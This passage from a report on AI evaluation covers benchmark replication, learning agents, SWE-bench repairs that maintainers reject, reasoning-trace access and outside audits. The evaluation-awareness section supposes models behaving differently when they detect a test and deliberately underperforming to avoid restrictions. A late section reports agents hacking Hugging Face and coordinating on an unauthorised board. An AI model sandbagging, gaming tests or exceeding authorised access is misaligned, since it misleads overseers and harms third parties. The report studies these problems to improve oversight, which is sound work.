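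*Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) separates three questions that a simple re-run mixes together: whether the original finding recurs with the original test set-up, whether it depends on that set-up, and whether it still holds for later models. The test used a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece. Before each move, the model had to name the squares where its opponent's royal piece might be and give each a probability.

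For every named square, the scoring takes the squared error

(p − y)²

where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the royal piece is there and 0 if it is not. It then subtracts the error of a guesser who gives every surviving piece the same probability. With 16 pieces left, a model that gives 90% to the wrong square gets 0.81 − 0.004, or about 0.81. If the square is right, it gets 0.01 − 0.88, or −0.87. A positive average means that the model did worse than even guessing.

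An earlier study had found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did very badly at this, and Joshi got the same result using the original set-up on new games, with an average of +0.053. Joshi then changed six parts of the set-up at once and tested the same model name on the same day. The average was 0.043 lower. Joshi also used the rebuilt set-up to compare two models under two limits on output length. Gemini 3.1 still did worse than guessing even odds, at +0.024 and +0.026, while Gemini 3.7 did slightly better, at −0.013 and −0.010.

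Rebuilding the test therefore changed the result about as much as changing the model did. Comparing the old model in the old set-up with the new model in the new one would have shown an improvement of about 0.066, which a reader might have credited entirely to the model. The like-for-like difference was about 0.037. Both figures are rough because the models chose how many squares to name, which affects the score. The two models also belong to different product tiers, so even the like-for-like difference cannot be attributed to the newer version alone.

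Joshi could not determine whether Google's service had also changed between the two testing periods. The estimated effect of any such change was −0.017, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to +0.016, which is compatible with no change or with one as large as the effect of rebuilding the test.

### Systems that are supposed to change

Some agents keep notes, tools or records of past work and use them in later tasks. Their performance is meant to change, so a single score at the end is especially hard to interpret. An agent that scores 70% may have learned a great deal or may have started at 70%.

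*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes four ways to observe such a system, each supporting a stronger conclusion than the last. Suppose the booking agent keeps notes on its repairs, and its owners test it on 50 tasks outside its daily work. The agent passes 50% of them before it starts, 70% after a month and 62% after three months.

A snapshot is one test of the final state, so it would show only the 62%. A stream tracks the agent's success on its daily jobs as they arrive, but the success rate could rise because the agent is learning or because the later jobs are easier. A repeated probe gives the agent the same or equivalent tasks at several points, so it would show both the rise to 70% and the partial loss afterwards. But the provider might have improved the model during the first month, in which case the notes would not explain all of the rise.

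The fourth design adds a matched reset, a second copy of the agent that takes the same tests with its notes erased. The benefit of the notes at time t is then

ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t)

where P_stateful is the score with the notes and P_reset is the score without them. Suppose the copy without notes scores 50%, 54% and 54%. The notes were worth 16 points after one month and 8 after three, so half of their benefit had survived. The fall from 70% to 62% alone would have suggested that the agent kept 12 of the 20 points it gained.

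A matched reset still doesn't show what made the notes useful. They might help just because they give the model more text to read. The paper therefore also recommends comparing against an agent that receives its full history as plain text, and giving all the agents equal computation. The test tasks should be new variants where possible, since an agent with a memory could write down the answers.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, measured how much an agent's score varies when it learns nothing. In each of three series, they gave an agent based on DeepSeek v4 Pro the same 40 programming tasks four times, without changing its instructions or model. The agent scored 67.5%, 67.5%, 65.0% and 60.0% in the first series. Its best and worst scores differed by 7.5 percentage points in that series, 5.0 in the second and 12.5 in the third. A seven-point gain by a learning agent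 would not have stood out from this variation.

The researchers then tried three learning methods that added text to the agent's instructions based on records of its own attempts. For each method and series, they subtracted the frozen agent's change in score from the learning agent's change and counted the difference as learning only if it exceeded the frozen agent's range. Seven of the nine results passed this test.

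That count may be too high. In one case, the learning agent gained 7.5 points while the frozen agent lost 7.5, a difference of 15 points. Adding the frozen agent's loss to the learning agent's gain is right if a problem with the service lowered both agents' scores. But if the frozen agent was just unlucky in its last run, the calculation counts that bad luck as learning by the other agent. The learning agents' own gains exceeded the frozen range in only three of the nine cases. With agents based on two other models, GLM and MiniMax, only three comparable results passed Li and colleagues' test, and no method passed it in every series with all three models.

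In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in board games. After each round of training games, an agent could revise a collection of tools, strategies and notes. It began every later game with no record of earlier conversations, so any lasting improvement had to come from what it had saved. The researchers tested it after each of 20 rounds on games it could not learn from.

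In the harder of two chess settings, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 37.5% at the start to an average of 73.3% over the last five tests. Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from nearly zero to 36.9%. Several other models hardly improved, and a few got worse. The starting scores come from only 12 games each, so Fable's could easily be off by 14 points, but a 36-point rise is still hard to attribute to luck.

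These gains did not always carry over to other conditions. The systems generally improved less, or less consistently, against stronger chess opponents. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most progress per dollar across chess, Go and Hex, but its mean score in NetHack, a long dungeon game, fell from about 570 to about 420. Claude Opus 4.8 got worse at Go and much better at Hex.

Claude Opus 5's results in Go show that a single score can mislead. It improved substantially over most of the rounds, but just before the last test it made a mistake in one of its own tools, and its score dropped sharply. The final score alone would have suggested that it had learned little, and the score from one round earlier would not have shown how fragile the improvement was.

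Singh and colleagues also examined the moves where agents went wrong. The agents that learned the least had often saved something relevant but did not use it. The better learners usually used what they had saved, but sometimes failed anyway. A judge model helped make these classifications. They do not prove that using a saved tool would have prevented the mistake.

Saved experience can also mislead an agent on new tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested agents on long research and engineering problems scored from 0 to 1. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 but lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's by 0.017. These shifts changed the models' ranking, so a ranking of agents without saved experience may be wrong after a few months of use.

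### From passing the tests to being useful

A model can perform consistently on a benchmark for years and still disappoint its users. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined this problem for SWE-bench Verified, which uses hidden tests to check whether an agent has fixed a bug. In a real project, the software's maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official version.

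METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and gave them 296 repairs that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only repairs that had passed the hidden tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They accepted each repair or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

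Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted rates across all tasks were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

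If the same rate applied to the booking agent's 124 passes, only about 62 would be as acceptable as the human repairs, and its score would fall from 62% to 31%. The maintainers would merge only about 42, because they also turn down a third of the human repairs.

Some rejected repairs were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or failed to fix the reported fault. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. The results were similar when METR counted a repair as good enough if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to acceptance, so minor disputes over style do not explain most of the gap.

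The adjustment for human repairs is uncertain because it relies on only 47 of them, and METR's intervals do not include this uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for human repairs could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of the AI repairs that passed, the adjusted figure would be between about 42% and 62%. Some maintainers may also have recognised a human repair that their project had already accepted, which would make the human rate too high and the gap too large.

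The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks that better instructions might fix many of the problems. Its results describe what a user would get from these agents without that help. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so later models might do better.

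METR assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the hidden tests. A check of 31 failed repairs, covering 27 tasks, found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution. But a different, equally good repair may fail such tests because programmers write them to check one particular change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* warned that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Replacing contaminated tasks would not close the gap that METR found if the new benchmark still relied only on tests.

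### When a model recognises the test

Using a test result to predict performance in real use assumes that the model will behave in much the same way in both. This assumption can fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A benchmark task may look different from ordinary work because its instructions are unusually complete, its customer has an invented name or its files have no recent activity. A model that has learned to associate such signs with tests could behave differently when it sees them.

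Recognising a test makes a model's score a less reliable guide to its performance in use only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose the booking agent recognises 80% of the benchmark's tasks as tests, works carefully on them and succeeds 70% of the time. On the other 20%, it checks less and succeeds 30% of the time. Its score would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. If nothing at the hotel chain looks like a test, its success rate there would be 30%, even if the faults were no harder than those in the benchmark.

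A score can also understate what a model can do. A model might do worse on purpose when it recognises a test, for example if its training had taught it that high scores lead to restrictions.

Repeating the benchmark would not reveal either problem, because the signs would be there every time. Adding more tasks written in the same style would make the score more precise, but it would still be misleading.

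A better check is to change the signs that a task is a test while keeping the work the same. An evaluator could take real repair jobs from the hotel chain, rewrite half of them with a benchmark's usual wording and file layout, and leave the rest unchanged. If the agent does better on the rewritten half, the signs affect its performance. The evaluator would still have to make sure that the new wording had not made the jobs clearer, since that could produce the same improvement.

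If the model writes in its reasoning that a task looks like a test and then changes its approach, the evaluator has good reason to investigate. But the model may also notice this without writing it down, just as models in the hint experiments often used a hint without mentioning it.

### Finding the cause of a disappointing result

Suppose the hotel chain adopts the booking agent in March because of its 62% score, and by September its engineers are accepting only 30% of the agent's repairs. The model may have changed, or the system around it may have, including the scaffold and any notes the agent has saved. The faults the agent is repairing for the chain may differ from those in the benchmark. Or the benchmark may never have measured the ability to write repairs that engineers would accept.

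The chain can start by rerunning the original 200 tasks with its current model and system. If the agent scores 45%, the model or the system has probably changed, since a 17-point drop is too large for ordinary variation between runs. The chain should then restore the March scaffold and settings and erase the agent's notes. A return to about 62% would suggest that the system caused the drop. If the score stays at 45%, the model is the likelier cause, and running the March snapshot would confirm or rule that out, if the developer still offers it.

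If the agent still scores 62% with its current model and system, the chain's engineers can review the 124 benchmark repairs that passed. If they reject about half, as the maintainers did in METR's study, the benchmark's standard for a repair is lower than the chain's. If they accept nearly all, the chain's faults are probably harder to repair than the benchmark's or of a different kind.

Evaluation awareness could also produce that last pattern, in which the agent repairs faults well on the benchmark and poorly at work. To check whether it did, the chain could include some of the benchmark's faults in the agent's ordinary jobs, rewritten to look like reports from its own hotels. If the agent repairs these as well as it did on the benchmark, it is struggling with the chain's real faults because they differ from the benchmark's. If it does much worse, and engineers can confirm that the rewriting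 did not make the faults harder to repair, its benchmark score depended on the test setting.

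## Where evidence about process is hard to obtain

The hotel chain's checks depend on access that other organisations control. The model's developer decides how long to offer the March snapshot and how much of the model's reasoning customers can read. The leaderboard's operator decides whether to publish the traces behind the 62% score. Outside evaluators face the same limits, and each limit blocks a different kind of evidence.

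### What hosted models return

Most leading models are closed, meaning that customers never receive a copy. Whether they can read its stated reasoning varies by company.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers current in November 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Otherwise, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning. Customers can send this copy back so the model can continue its work, but they can't read it. Some models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

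OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, as Google does for Gemini. According to *Reasoning models*, in a version written for GPT-5.5, OpenAI provides these summaries on request and reports how many tokens the model spent on reasoning. By contrast, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* says that customers receive the reasoning text itself.

| Company | Readable reasoning by default | Most an ordinary customer can get |
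|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (recent Claude models) | None | Summary |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | None | Summary |
| Google (Gemini 3) | None | Summary |
| DeepSeek (thinking mode) | Full text | Full text |

Evaluators with a private agreement may see more of a model's reasoning than ordinary customers do. In 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact the company's sales team. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the hint experiments, still returned its full reasoning to everyone then.

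Those experiments checked whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint, and a summary can omit that acknowledgement. Suppose a model acknowledges a hint 70% of the time and the summary keeps 80% of these acknowledgements. The evaluator then sees an acknowledgement in 56% of cases and can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out of the others. Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a passing remark that the model remembers the maintainers' repair might not count as a key idea.

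Mohl and colleagues cite some evidence that summaries of agents' traces lose useful detail. BenchGuard, a tool that looks for faults in benchmarks, found 83.3% of the known faults in one scientific benchmark without traces and 91.7% with full traces. On a second benchmark, only summaries of the traces were available, and adding them helped inconsistently. This comparison is weak evidence because the benchmarks differ in other ways too. The first result also covers only one model, and the gain was a single fault if the benchmark had 12 known faults.

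Anthropic cites "preventing misuse" as a reason for returning summaries of a model's reasoning, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written when o3 and o4-mini were current, cites safety. Raw reasoning could contain dangerous details that the final answer omits, and a competitor could use it to train a rival model. Evaluators might also prefer some secrecy, because if customers routinely read the raw text, developers would have a reason to train models to write reasoning that looks good, which would make it less informative.

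Researchers who need the full text of a model's reasoning can study open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to display their reasoning and says the company's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". Results from gpt-oss can suggest what to look for in GPT-5.5, but they can't show how GPT-5.5 reached a particular answer.

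### Closed weights and undisclosed training data

Probing, circuit analysis and causal interventions require access to a model's activations, which a text-only service does not provide. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can use these methods on a closed model. For example, the developer of Claude 3.5 Haiku ran the study of how it does addition. Outsiders can repeat the method on an open-weight model, but the results may not apply to another company's model, since even near-identical copies of BERT learned different rules.

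Having a model's weights doesn't solve the problem of contamination, because the weights don't include a list of the training texts. The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a similar check from 2024, in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared models' performance on the programming problems most and least similar to the training data. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may arise because common kinds of problem are easier, but nobody could have measured it without the training data.

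When a model's training data is undisclosed, outsiders have to rely on indirect checks, such as changing the numbers in old problems, but these can miss contamination. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but a list of broad sources would not show whether the data included a particular benchmark question.

Developers can search their own data, and some disclose when they find a problem. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI, in its GPT-5.5 announcement, attached a warning about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic reported in a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some tasks in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra objects that the companies still publish the headline scores. The warnings are useful, but readers can't judge how much memorisation raised a score without knowing which tasks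 a screen flagged and how the screen worked.

Companies also report scores on benchmarks that nobody else can see. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Keeping a benchmark private protects it from contamination, since the tasks never appear online, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty tasks, reading the traces or repeating the test. A trusted third party could keep the tasks secret and run the test for every developer, so that no company would be grading its own models.

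### Traces that stay private

Without traces, outsiders can't tell whether an agent copied an answer or diagnosed the problem, or whether it failed because it was weak or because the test was broken. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers and benchmark makers to object to publishing traces because of contamination, trade secrets and privacy.

All three concerns apply to the booking agent. Its traces contain the benchmark's bug reports, the library's files and sometimes the maintainers' repairs, so a future model trained on them could memorise the tasks. The traces also contain the scaffold's prompts and tool instructions, which a company may have spent months refining. Once the agent works for the hotel chain, its traces will include guests' names and travel dates.

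Some leaderboards publish their traces anyway. Kirgis and colleagues name SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a command line. Mohl and colleagues also released the traces from their study, which cover 11 benchmarks. For sensitive traces, Kirgis and colleagues propose redaction, gated access for independent evaluators, or both.

Redaction works well for guests' names, because readers can still see how the agent worked when each name is replaced with a label. It works less well for answers, because if the publisher blanks out the maintainers' repair, readers can't see that the copying agent's edit matched it. Giving every copy of the repair the same label would show the match, but readers would have to trust whoever applied the labels.

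Gated access lets approved evaluators read the complete trace if they keep it confidential. This addresses most of the objections to publication but limits how many people can check the evaluators' conclusions. The two teams that audited τ-Bench Airline disagreed about some of its tasks, which nobody would have known if only one team had been given access.

An organisation that won't release traces can at least publish its verdict on each task. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-bench Pro, found that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and retracted its February recommendation. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the finding but not the labels for individual tasks.

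If 60 of the booking benchmark's 200 tasks were broken but not labeled as such, the agent's 124 passes could include anywhere from none to all 60 of them. Its score on the 140 sound tasks could be anywhere from 46% (64 passes) to 89% (124 passes). With a list of the broken tasks, anyone who had the agent's item-level results could calculate the exact score.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an "audit trail" covering how people reviewed the tasks, the tests' unstated requirements, how the makers limited leaks, and a separate score for any cleaner subset. Kirgis and colleagues suggest a public register of each benchmark's known faults, which people currently have to piece together from papers, blog posts and social media. Neither proposal requires publishing traces, although someone still has to read them to find the faults.

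Even a released trace may leave out information an evaluator needs. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, scored traces on whether they recorded the information needed to reconstruct an agent's decision, such as what the agent was permitted to do and what a safety monitor could see. Traces from four sources scored between 0.458 and 0.833 out of 1. None recorded everything needed to replay a decision under changed conditions, so evaluators cannot run the most direct test of why the agent made it.

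Four sources are too few to show how common such gaps are, and the score reflects one researcher's choice of 12 fields. But evaluators can most easily prevent missing information before a run starts. For example, they can't recover a permission setting afterwards if the harness never saved it.

### Long runs and few long tasks

Some evidence is hard to get because extracting it takes too much time. Mohl and colleagues report that the longest runs, which use 100 million tokens or more per task, are too long for people to review. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, which would take a person 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The trace itself may be much shorter, because token counts can include text that the model processed again at every step, but it would still usually be too long to read from start to finish.

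Judge models can read more than people can, though their accuracy varies widely by type of fault. People can then check the passages that a judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Sampling is useful for finding a fault that recurs throughout a run, but it is likely to miss a single decisive action, such as opening the file that contains the answer.

The cost also limits repeated runs and ablations. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each attempt would cost between $100 and $1,000. Running 200 tasks five times would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and an ablation would double that.

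Evaluators can save money by limiting how many tokens an agent may use, but that changes what they measure. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which agents' performance on cybersecurity tasks kept rising as their token budgets grew by orders of magnitude. A cheap test could therefore badly underrate an agent that a well-funded user would run for longer. Testing a small set of tasks at several budgets would at least show whether the score is still rising at the largest one.

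Long tasks are also scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks that METR uses to estimate time horizons would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each of the five would pass them all once in 32 tries. If an agent passes three, its success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. One faulty task would move the measured rate by 20 percentage points.

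The shortage affects time horizons because METR estimates them from a curve that relates success to task length. Suppose an agent passes 90% of tasks that take a person eight hours, so its odds of success are 9 to 1. If those odds fall to a third each time the length doubles, they reach even, or 50% success, at 32 hours. If they fall by only half with each doubling, they reach even at 72 hours. Results on eight-hour tasks can't distinguish these curves, and results on five longer tasks can distinguish them only roughly.

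METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", which is less informative than an exact figure but better supported. More precise estimates will require more long tasks, and someone has to write each one and work out how long it would take a skilled person.

### Results that nobody can repeat

If the developer withdraws the March snapshot before September, the hotel chain can no longer find out whether the model caused the fall in its agent's performance. It can still read old traces and have its engineers regrade old repairs. But it can't rerun the tasks on that model, vary their wording or remove a tool, so it is limited to the evidence it recorded while the model was available. The best preparation is to keep full traces and repeated runs, because both remain useful after the model is withdrawn.

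Unreleased models present the same difficulty from the start. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to TNW, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

A Lean proof is excellent evidence for a result. If it passes the check, the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions, whatever the reputation of the company that produced it. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but they can do that without access to the model. If the theorem is new, the model can't have copied its proof from an earlier paper.

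A finished proof doesn't record how the model found it. The model could have succeeded on its first attempt or after 10,000 failures, and it could have had a mathematician's suggestion at the decisive step. These possibilities imply very different chances that the model will solve the next problem.

A count of successes also does not give a success rate. The 722 manuscripts would represent 72% of 1,000 attempted problems but only 0.7% of 100,000. To estimate the model's ability, an evaluator would need a list of every problem OpenAI gave it, including the failures, and a record of any human help. It would be better still for outside mathematicians to choose new problems in advance and have OpenAI run the model on them under agreed limits. This would not require OpenAI to release the model.

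### Letting outside evaluators in

Kirgis and colleagues object that developers ask the public to trust benchmark results without evidence when they release models. Developers' reasons for secrecy are mainly reasons not to publish their records, and don't rule out letting independent evaluators see them. An evaluator could inspect the records in confidence and report what they mean without revealing test answers, customers' names or dangerous details. Three recent arrangements partly allow this.

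In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the site for public datasets, over several days, coordinating the attack on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI afterwards let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on site for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents' activity between 26 June and 13 July.

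Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. Readers can't check this, but it is more reassuring coming from outside researchers than it would be from OpenAI. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation still thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive. The commenter called for editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making such investigations compulsory after severe incidents.

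Investigators also cannot answer some of the most important questions about process in six days at a company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

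Embedded evaluators could start work before anything goes wrong. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Evaluators working inside a company could examine unreleased models and ask for records while they still exist. Their usefulness will depend on whether they can read raw reasoning and training data, choose what to examine, and publish conclusions that the company dislikes. The pledges are voluntary, so a company could withdraw its invitation.

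Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the office can do this to investigate systemic risks, or when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the law. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

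Article 92 doesn't name traces, raw reasoning or weights, so the Commission may have to argue that "other technical means" includes them. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn its conclusions without seeing the evidence. But the Commission can demand access without a company's consent, which METR's visit and the embedded evaluators both depend on.
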